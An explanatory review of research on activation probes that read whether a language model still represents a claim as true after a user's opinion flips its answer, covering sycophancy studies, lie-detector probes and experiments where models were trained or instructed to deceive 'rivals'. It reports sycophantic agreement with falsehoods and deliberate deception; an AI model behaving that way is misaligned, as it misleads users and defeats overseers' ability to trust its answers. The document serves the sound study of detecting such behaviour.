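# Do a language model's internal truth representations survive a user's opinion? Activation probes as a signal for fact verification

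## Spoken verdicts, internal readings and how the two are compared

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly picking from those probabilities. When people ask a chatbot whether a claim is true, the answer can depend on how they ask. Since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for a second source of evidence in the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a claim is true, and compare its output with what the model writes.

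In an invented example that is easier than most cases, a user asks a model whether the claim "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and the model answers no. In a fresh conversation, the user repeats the question and adds "I believe this is true", and the model answers yes. The model's spoken verdict is the answer it writes, or the answer option to which it gives the highest probability. The question alone is the neutral prompt, and the question with the user's opinion added is the framed prompt. A flip is a correct verdict on the neutral prompt followed by a wrong one on the framed prompt. The main questions are whether anything inside the model still represents the claim as false after a flip, and if so, whether a fact verifier, a system that takes in claims and returns true or false, could rely on it. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice and trivia questions, which differ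 from real fact-checking.

Researchers who collect flips first have to check that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reserves the word sycophancy for agreement with falsehoods that the model can recognise, and drops every fact that the model misjudges, since agreement on an unfamiliar subject may come from ignorance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps a four-option exam question only if the correct letter scores highest without an opinion in the prompt and at least one wrong option overtakes it when presented as the user's view. If several wrong options do, the dataset uses the one that sways the model most. This selects the model's worst cases, so the results may not carry over to milder prompts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) defines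 a flip more narrowly, counting only switches to the answer that the user suggested.

### How far wording moves the spoken verdict

A user's stated opinion is only one way to slant a question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics, and ran the text questions on nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They slanted each question at three levels. At the root level, the question names an option ("Is this a consumer question?", asked about a dispute that belongs under court procedure). At the propositional level, a neutral question comes with a premise that favours one option. The global level combines the two.

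On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55 to 62% with neutral wording, 70 to 90% when the wording named the right option, and 48 to 62% when it named a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, did a point or two better with a wrong option named than with neutral wording. Accuracy differed widely between the levels behind these averages. When only the question named a wrong option, accuracy ranged from 27.5% for Mistral 7B to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. With a misleading premise and a neutral question, it was 67 to 85%, above the neutral range, so the premise alone can hardly have done much harm. Kim and colleagues also found that none of the nine models got every yes/no variant of any case right, though this is a severe test because one case yields more than fifty yes/no questions.

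None of this is sycophancy in the strict sense, because no user in these prompts professes a belief. Kim and colleagues also distinguish a false presupposition in a question from social pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) directly tests the effect of stated opinions on eleven recent commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang and Zhang replay a short conversation that contains a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback from the user, then replay it without that line. They measure the line's effect as the difference in how often the answer changes. On 240 short moral dilemmas, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by zero for Claude Opus 5.

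The deleted-line control matters because models also change their answers for no visible reason. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers with no pushback. A raw count of changes also mixes good ones with bad ones. On arithmetic problems, where the correct answer is known, Huang and Zhang found that the same opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, because it tended to redo the sum. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Here, "flip" means only a change from right to wrong. Outside researchers cannot read the internal states of these eleven closed systems, so the probing experiments use open-weight models.

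### What there is to read inside a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token from that token's vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vectors at a given token and layer activations. LLaMA-2-7B, which several early studies used, has 32 layers, and each of its activation vectors has 4,096 entries.

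Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it matters where a probe reads the activations. Suppose the user writes the Chicago claim first and then "I believe this is true". The activations at the full stop after "Canada" are identical to those in a neutral prompt that begins with the same words, because the opinion comes later. A probe that reads there will trivially pass any test of robustness to the opinion. The test is informative only if the opinion comes before the claim or the probe reads at a token after the opinion.

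A linear probe turns an activation vector **h** into a probability with the logistic formula:

p(true | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The researcher collects activations for statements labelled true or false, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights **w** and the offset b so that the formula reproduces the labels as well as possible. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The weights **w** define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a given activation lies. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is called a truth direction. A simpler method finds a direction without fitting, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. A frozen probe is one trained under one condition and applied unchanged to another. Here, the probe is trained on neutral prompts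 and applied to framed ones.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene in the computation. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and observe how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement about Chicago followed by "This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt again, replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the stored one, and let the rest of the computation continue. They recorded how far the balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE" shifted, and repeated this for every token and layer.

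The name of the city, the end of the statement with its full stop, and the end of the prompt each had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark fed the activations at the end of the prompt into the model's output layer, which normally receives only the last layer's result, and the highest-scoring tokens were variants of "true". This technique, the logit lens, shows which answer scores highest at an intermediate layer. The activations over the full stop come earlier. Marks and Tegmark took them to represent whether the whole statement is true, and used them as the input to their probes.

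Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve as a plot of true positives against false positives at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false claims above true ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained on plain true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.070 on a test where each correct answer broke a formatting instruction and each wrong one obeyed it.

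AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a verifier needs one to return a verdict. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that a frozen probe for sycophantic replies carried over to new questions and close paraphrases. When users pushed back after the answer, a kind of pressure absent from the probe's training data, its accuracy at the original threshold was 50.8%, about chance. Accuracy this low can result from a loss of the information, or only from all the scores moving to one side of the threshold.

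### Three kinds of probe

Papers in this area use "truth probe" and "lie detector" loosely, for probes that measure different things. Comparing what each probe should return on the Chicago flip, where the model has just agreed with a false claim, helps to distinguish them.

| Probe | What the label records in training | Usual place of the reading | Correct output on the Chicago flip |
|---|---|---|---|
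| Claim-truth probe | Whether a stated claim is true | End of the claim | "False" |
| Answer probe | Which answer option is correct | Last token before the reply | The option "No" |
| Honesty probe | Whether the model's reply departs from what it would otherwise answer | The reply, or a question after it | "Departs" |

A claim-truth probe needs a full statement, so for multiple-choice questions *LUMOS* (2026) joins the question to each of the four options, scores the four texts separately and picks the option with the highest score. An answer probe reads the activations once, just before the model replies to a prompt that lists all the options. Those activations must also hold whatever is about to produce the reply. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give differ on flips but are mostly the same on neutral prompts, so a probe trained on neutral prompts may have learned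 to predict either one.

Assessing a reply with an honesty probe requires a standard for what the model would otherwise have answered. von Klinski and colleagues sampled five replies to each question under a plain assistant prompt and treated the answer as the model's default only if it was consistent. They also dropped questions on which the default was factually wrong. Some honesty probes are trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or untruthful, and another is trained on the model's yes or no when the researcher asks "Did you lie?" straight after an answer. Such probes could in principle detect a flip, because the reply contradicts the default, but experiments need to establish whether agreement with a user resembles an instructed lie in the activations. If the model gives its default answer and that answer is false, even a perfect honesty probe will not flag it.

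Other probes are trained to detect sycophantic behaviour itself. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits the same logistic formula to examples labelled as sycophantic or not. A verifier may be able to use such a probe to decide when to distrust a verdict. Rejecting the verdict on a two-option question corrects it, since only the other answer is left, but on a four-option question three candidates remain.

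### Where the idea came from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal representation of whether a statement is true to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, while after the true version it may move on to the other planets. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. When they asked OPT-6.7B directly whether the sentences were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it was right about 54% of the time.

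That gap made the method look strong, but the spoken baseline was a weak one. OPT-6.7B could barely do the task when asked, so the comparison says little about models that can. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, the classifier's accuracy was at best 64%, although its AUROC at that layer was 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell then used part of the data to find a better threshold, which turned out to be 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the remainder rose to 71%. They also simply asked GPT-4 about the sentences, and it was right on 84.4%. For someone who wants facts checked, the spoken verdict of a better model beat the internal reading of a worse one. (Their classifier, incidentally, was a small neural network with three hidden layers; linear probes became the norm later.)

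*Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative sentences, and that Levinstein and Herrmann showed it failed on sentences with "not". The classifier might have learned which words go together rather than which sentences are true. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark used negation to separate truth from plausibility. Among their negated statements about cities, true sentences tended to be less probable, with a correlation of −0.63 between truth and probability. Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on data of this kind. Probes trained on truth did much better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers labelled Spanish-English translations with more than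 95% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark also pushed activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model would treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from averages scored 0.85 and the one from logistic fitting scored 0.33, though the two classified statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. With simple, uncontroversial statements, they also could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", a limitation that bears directly on user opinions.

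*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism, close to Azaria and Mitchell's hunch, by which a text predictor could form a truth direction. The paper trains a single-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. The model first memorises individual facts and, much later in training, learns to separate true from false, because the distinction helps it predict what comes next. If large models learn the distinction this way, it should be sensitive to the surrounding text, including any opinion the user has stated there.

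*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a disagreement between a probe and a spoken verdict means that the model represents the right answer internally but states a wrong one. It tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its opening example, a model gives 70% to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, and the probe gives 90% to that answer being wrong. Probes were more accurate than spoken answers on average, though for GPT-J the gap was less than a point on one dataset (62.5 against 61.8%) and more than twenty on another (71.0 against 50.4%). Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three datasets. More often, one of them was unsure, or each did better on a different part of the data. On science questions, a weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy, higher than either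 alone. The probes' advantage also depended on training, since the probe had seen many labelled examples and the model none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the questions, its spoken answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

Flips are better evidence here than a disagreement between the probe and the spoken verdict alone. In a flip, the model has already given the right verdict on the same claim, so we don't have to infer from the probe that the answer was available to it.

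### The share of flips a probe recovers

The figure to look for, then, is the probe's accuracy on flips alone. Call it flip recovery:

flip recovery = (flips on which the probe, reading the framed prompt, is right) / (all flips)

A hypothetical example shows why overall accuracy can't replace this measure. A model judges 1,000 claims as true or false. It gets 900 right on neutral prompts but only 700 of those right on framed prompts, and it misjudges the other 100 claims on both. That leaves 200 flips, where the verdict changes from right to wrong. A frozen probe reads the activations on the framed prompts.

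| Claims | Number | Framed verdict right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both prompts | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Flips | 200 | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong on both prompts | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 770 |

Flip recovery is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Overall, the probe scores 77%, compared with 70% for the framed verdict and 90% for the neutral verdict.

The spoken verdict is wrong on every flip by definition, so a probe that only tracked the coming answer would recover none of them. Random guessing would recover half on true/false claims and a quarter with four options. The probe's 70% is therefore better than chance, though by less than it may seem. Interpreting it also requires the same probe's accuracy on the neutral versions of the same 200 claims. If that were 72%, the user's opinion would have barely affected the probe, which would be mediocre even without it. An accuracy of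 95% would mean that the opinion had damaged the internal reading as well as the answer.

Flip recovery is easy to inflate. If users in the test endorse only false claims, every flip involves a false claim, so a probe that always returns "false" recovers them all. A probe that always contradicts the spoken verdict also recovers every flip, but it would be right on only 300 of the 1,000 claims in the example above. A fair test needs both true claims that the user doubts and false claims that the user believes. It must also report how many correct spoken verdicts the probe being tested would overturn, which is 100 for the probe in the example.

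An operator might keep the spoken verdict and use the probe only to flag claims for review when the two disagree. In the example they disagree on 270 claims, and the probe is right on 170 of those, or 63%. This would flag 170 of the 300 wrong verdicts, but also 100 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the time and money needed to recheck the flagged claims.

The hardest baseline for a probe to beat is the 900 obtained with neutral wording. An operator who can delete "I believe this is true" and ask again gets the neutral verdict without needing activations or training data. A probe-based verifier therefore has to prove useful where the user's opinion is hard to remove, such as when it runs through a long conversation or is part of the claim's own wording.

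## What a probe score can and cannot be said to measure

A verifier that reads activations needs a probe that still tracks truth when the user is wrong. Researchers often train probes on prompts with no pressure toward a false answer, where the label "true" can coincide with other labels. The probe may have learned any of these labels, and its accuracy on similar prompts can't show which. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a game simple enough that the researcher knows every candidate label.

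### A game with allies and rivals

The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions to the model, states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The rules require the model to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. The model answers with one of two letters, and each trial reassigns the letters to 0 and 1, so the letter alone does not show which value the model gave.

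On ally trials, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer. Fitting a probe to predict either one on these trials therefore uses the same labels and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the labels are opposites, so a probe that tracks the bit ranks those trials correctly, while a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks them in reverse.

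Reversing every label swaps which trials should score higher, so an AUROC of x becomes 1 − x, with ties counting as half. For any probe fitted on ally trials and scored on rival trials,

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A probe that scores 0.1 as a detector of truth scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model or layer.

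For the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. The probes read the activations at the last token before the reply. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the bit perfectly, so the 0.006 alone does not show that the training had taught the model to hide or discard it.

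The mixed probe is more than the ally probe with its sign reversed, because the activations must contain some further feature that tracks the bit. To recover the bit from the prescribed answer alone, a probe would have to keep the answer for allies and invert it for rivals, and no weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "ally or rival" does that.

The table gives the final-layer results for this model and four others from the same study.

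| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, fitted on ally trials | Truth AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

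The last two models had learned to give rivals the same value every time, which is false about half the time, yet their ally-fitted probes stayed well above chance. A probe can therefore work on rival trials despite perfect aliasing, but nobody can tell from the ally trials whether it will. The layer also matters, because in the models whose final-layer reading inverted, the ally-fitted probe had reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

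Jayabahu points out two weaknesses in the comparison. Mixed fitting used 700 trials and ally fitting about 350, and no run used equal numbers, so the gap doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. The second weakness limits the claim more. The prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a stored copy of the input rather than anything the model has worked out.

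A variant of the game tests for copying by giving the model a bit to work out instead of stating it. The prompt gives two queue lengths, such as 74 and 21, and a rule that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. That delay counts against simple copying. But no model in this variant deceived rivals reliably. In a repeat run, where the model lied to rivals on 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on only 73.3%, the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374, far from the near-zero values in the original game. The strongest form of the result therefore rests on facts stated in the model's prompt, whereas a fact-checker mostly deals with claims whose truth is not stated there.

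### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree

A researcher who compares several framings has to decide whether to train one probe and freeze it or train a new one for each framing. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and read the final layer. A single probe, fitted under one reference wording and frozen, had truth AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which, taken alone, would suggest that some wordings had inverted the model's internal representation.

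The gap was widest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified that wording's ally trials perfectly, so the usual check on held-out data of the same kind as the training data could not have distinguished them. A refitted probe's score can drop because the activations changed or because the probe changed.

A frozen probe can fail even when the model's activations still contain the information. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on stated bits to the queue problems without refitting them, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, though probes refitted on those problems reached 1.000. Studies of user pressure should report both scores, because the frozen score measures whether an existing verifier would still work, and the refitted score measures whether any linear probe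 can find the information.

### From secret bits to user opinions

Jayabahu's game contains no user opinions, so applying its result to sycophancy is an inference. Suppose a researcher trains an answer probe on neutral prompts and keeps only the true/false claims that the model judges correctly. The truth label then always matches the answer the model is about to give, just as it matched the prescribed answer in the game. When a user's opinion flips the model to the wrong verdict, the two labels are opposites. Across such flips, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the coming answer must therefore sum to one.

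A frozen probe may score below 0.5 on flips for at least two reasons. The user's opinion may have altered whatever the activations hold about the claim, or the probe may have been tracking the upcoming answer from the start. In a similar failure in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of truthfulness did not carry over to sycophantic answers, and aliasing is one of several possible causes.

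A high score on flips shows that the probe isn't tracking the answer the model is about to give, but the probe could still be returning the opposite of the user's view. A probe trained without user opinions is unlikely to have learned to do this, but one trained on prompts containing opinions could have. With four answer options, the correct option and the user's option differ on a flip without being exact opposites, so the researcher can count how often the probe picks the correct option, the user's option or one of the other two.

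The aliasing becomes complete when researchers drop the claims that the model misjudges, as they commonly do, because truth and the model's coming answer then match in every training example. In the earlier example, where the model judged 900 of 1,000 neutral claims correctly, keeping the other 100 would add some cases where the two differ. But those are poor training examples, since the model's activations may contain no trace of the correct answer. A claim-truth probe is less exposed because it reads at the end of the claim, when the model isn't about to reply. Its labels still coincide with the answer the model would give if asked, and with what most people believe.

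*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a truth probe on neutral prompts, then uses the probe's output to select the cases in which the model supposedly knows that the user is wrong. Training on neutral prompts can't establish that the probe measures what the model knows rather than the answer it would give. The selection may still be right, but it needs support from cases where the model's knowledge and its answer differ.

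Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases without any user pressure. Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters each wrote eight answers to every question in two sets, one of mathematics problems and one about film actors. For each question that a model answered both rightly and wrongly, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each was correct. Only confident judgements were kept. Lu then computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of wrong answers from that of right ones in one set, and applied it to cases from the other set where correctness and the model's judgement disagreed.

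The direction was computed from labels that recorded only correctness, but in all eight comparisons it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu also computed a direction for correctness with the model's judgement balanced out. On the other set of questions, this second direction's AUROC for correctness was between 0.167 and 0.441, below chance every time.

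This is the closest evidence for the inference about opinions, but it is narrow. Lu selected confident conflicts, which may be rare in ordinary use, and tested only directions computed from averages. An endorsed error also differs from a flip, where the model's neutral and framed verdicts disagree. Lu's results don't show which verdict a direction that tracks the model's judgement would follow in that case.

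### Which training examples separate truth from the user's view

If the training prompts include opinions, the user's view becomes another label that can coincide with truth. The table shows each combination of user view and truth, using "Toronto is in Canada" as the true claim and "Chicago is in Canada" as the false one.

| | User says that the claim is true | User says that the claim is false |
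|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | User right: truth and the user's view agree | User wrong: they differ |
| Chicago is in Canada | User wrong: they differ | User right: they agree |

If users in the training data are always right, a probe can fit every label by copying the user's view, and if they are always wrong, it can do so by inverting that view. Neither shortcut works if users endorse every claim, because a constant opinion can't predict a varying label. But then "the claim is true" coincides with "the user is right", and a probe that learned the latter would misclassify claims that users deny. Balanced data contain equal numbers of true claims endorsed, true claims denied, false claims endorsed and false claims denied. The user's view then matches the truth on exactly half the examples, as does the label "the user is right", so a probe can't fit the labels by learning either one.

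Even with all four cells filled, a probe may track the model's coming answer instead of the truth. If the model resists every mistaken user in the training data, its verdict equals the truth in all four cells, so the data can't separate the two. The two cells with mistaken users therefore have to include flips, labelled with the truth. This applies Jayabahu's mixed fitting to opinions. That method requires labelled cases of the failure, which an operator may not have for a model that deceives on purpose. Flips are far easier to produce, because a researcher can take a claim whose truth value is known, add a false opinion and keep the cases where the verdict changes. It is an open question whether a probe trained on those flips works on other subjects and other ways of voicing an opinion.

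Two recent datasets for probes that detect sycophantic replies partly separate sycophancy from agreement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a professor states a belief and asks for the assistant's view, and a reply counts as sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim. Replies that agree with a professor who is right make up 29% of the non-sycophantic class, and a probe that has learned only to detect agreement gets them wrong. But the other 71% of that class disagree with the professor, and the two classes are equal in size, so such a probe would still be right on about 86% of the examples. An overall accuracy of, say, 88% would therefore be very little evidence that a probe detects more than agreement.

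*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* goes further and gives the assistant the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right.", after a true claim and a false one, so the wording of the reply can't reveal the label. But because the reply always agrees, it is labelled "sycophantic" exactly when the user's claim is false, and a probe for the claim's truth, with its sign reversed, would fit the data just as well. This would not matter for fact verification, but in a study of sycophancy as a behaviour it leaves unclear what the probe measures.

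### Alice's opinion

A different response to the problem is to train probes without truth labels. Burns and colleagues proposed the best-known method of this type, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It completes each question in two ways, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises, summed over all questions,

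[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. The hope was that few features other than knowledge would behave this consistently.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. Set the probe's probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions of the question to p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss is as low as it can be, but the probe tracks only whether the number of letters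 is even. The proof shows only that the loss can't rule out such probes. Which probe training finds depends on which property stands out most in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Their prompts described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and they randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" after each review. CCS and two other methods that train without truth labels learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The same methods classified the reviews well when the prompts didn't mention Alice.

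Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might have detected whether the answer at the end of the prompt repeated the word Alice had used, rather than representing her opinion. Either way, the result bears on the two-by-two design. Because Alice's opinion was random, the data contained all four combinations of sentiment and opinion, yet the methods without labels still learned to predict the opinion instead of the sentiment. A logistic probe trained on the correct labels, which the study used as an upper limit, worked well in every experiment. Balanced data can separate truth from opinion only if the probe is also trained with labels for the one it is meant to learn.

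A subtler variant leaves out Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The model has to sort texts by topic, and the prompt includes worked examples with Alice's answers. Alice dislikes capitalism, so she answers incorrectly when the topic is a company and correctly otherwise. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, followed Alice's answers on company texts. The other methods remained accurate on those texts.

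Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) responded with a correction in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the activations of the two completions, which largely cancels the difference between a true completion and a false one and keeps what the two share, such as Alice's remark. They then sort these averages into clusters and rescale the activations within each cluster separately, which removes most of the remark's effect before training. With Alice's stated opinion in the prompt, this raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.56 to 0.77. A simpler method, which takes the direction of greatest variation, improved only from 0.68 to 0.69. The labelled probe reached 0.85.

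Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker effect before correction. Few of their uncorrected CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and most were close to chance. The effect did not replicate in the company variant, where most probes stayed accurate and none adopted Alice's implied view. The researchers tentatively attribute this to model size, 7 billion parameters against 70 billion. If they are right, larger models represent other people's views more prominently and the problem could be worse for the systems now in use, but one failed replication on smaller models is weak evidence for such a trend.

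Mistral-7B's own topic choices did change in the company variant, where Laurito and colleagues measured its accuracy at 0.96 after ordinary examples and 0.39 after examples of Alice's bias. The greatest-variation probe classified every company text correctly. This resembles a probe recovering the right answer when a model flips, but the prompt ended with "Alice says", so a wrong choice was the natural continuation and need not involve deference. Laurito and colleagues also say that their correction does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

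### Claims that a model holds neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption made so far that the model has some view of each claim. People assign the labels for training a probe by consulting maps and reference works. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never saw the name Bissau in training has no basis for calling it false. A probe trained to return "false" there has to rely on something else, such as how the sentence is worded. Conversely, if a model has absorbed a falsehood, a probe that read the model's knowledge perfectly would be marked wrong on that claim.

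Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write K for everything that a model has absorbed in training and define three cases for a claim φ, where ¬φ is its negation and ζ and ξ are thresholds:

- true for the model, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false for the model, if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both probabilities fall below their thresholds

A probe with two outputs has no output for claims where the model lacks support for both sides. A score of 0.5 doesn't identify these claims, because it can also mean that the probe is bad at separating true from false claims of that kind. The logistic formula puts every score between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the score a calibrated probability.

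Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names to create claims that no model could know, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on these claims and on real ones about cities, medicines and word meanings. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented claims as true or false, even with an added calibration step that allowed them to abstain. The researchers' own method trains separate detectors for true, false and neither, and searches all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last one. It did better on both familiar and new subjects. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites. Invented names are an imperfect stand-in for real gaps in knowledge, and the labels for the real claims still came from databases, so the evaluation partly depends on the proxy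 that the researchers criticise.

The "neither" case makes flips harder to interpret, because a model forced to answer true or false about something it doesn't know will be right about half the time, and an opinion can presumably sway it easily. Suppose 50 of the 200 flips in the earlier example began as lucky guesses. A perfect reading of the model's knowledge would recover the 150 real ones and, by chance, about 25 of the others, for a score of 87.5%. The 12.5-point shortfall would come from the guesses, not from the user's opinion damaging a stored truth. Asking each neutral question several times, in different words, would help remove some of these guesses before the test begins.

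An operator who wants facts checked may not care whether a label matches the model's knowledge, only whether it is correct. But the model's knowledge still limits the probe, because reading the activations more accurately can't supply a fact the model never learned. A third output, alongside true and false, would at least let a verifier pass claims about such facts on to a search engine or a person.

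### Decodable, believed and used

A high AUROC shows that a property is decodable, meaning that some simple function of the activations predicts it on the test data. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four further conditions for calling a representation a belief, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a statement's paraphrase gets the same reading and its negation gets the opposite one. The same probe should work across subjects, and the model should use the representation in producing its output.

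Accuracy is the easiest condition to test but the weakest on its own, because researchers have to train probes on settled, unambiguous facts. Those facts also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so an accurate probe could be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein measured how badly Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe does on sentences with "not". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that its own truth probes, which generalise well to other datasets, may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

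Coherence is harder to judge when the change to the prompt is a user's opinion. Unlike a paraphrase, "I believe this is true" adds information, which can be evidence if the user is knowledgeable. A probe score that shifts slightly after an expert disagrees could therefore still reflect a coherent belief. But on an elementary fact such as Chicago's location, one person's opinion should barely change the score.

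A probe score does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by removing the linear information about the property from the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, warns that removal seldom leaves everything else intact, so a change in behaviour may come from damage to something else. Activation patching instead tests whether inserting the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

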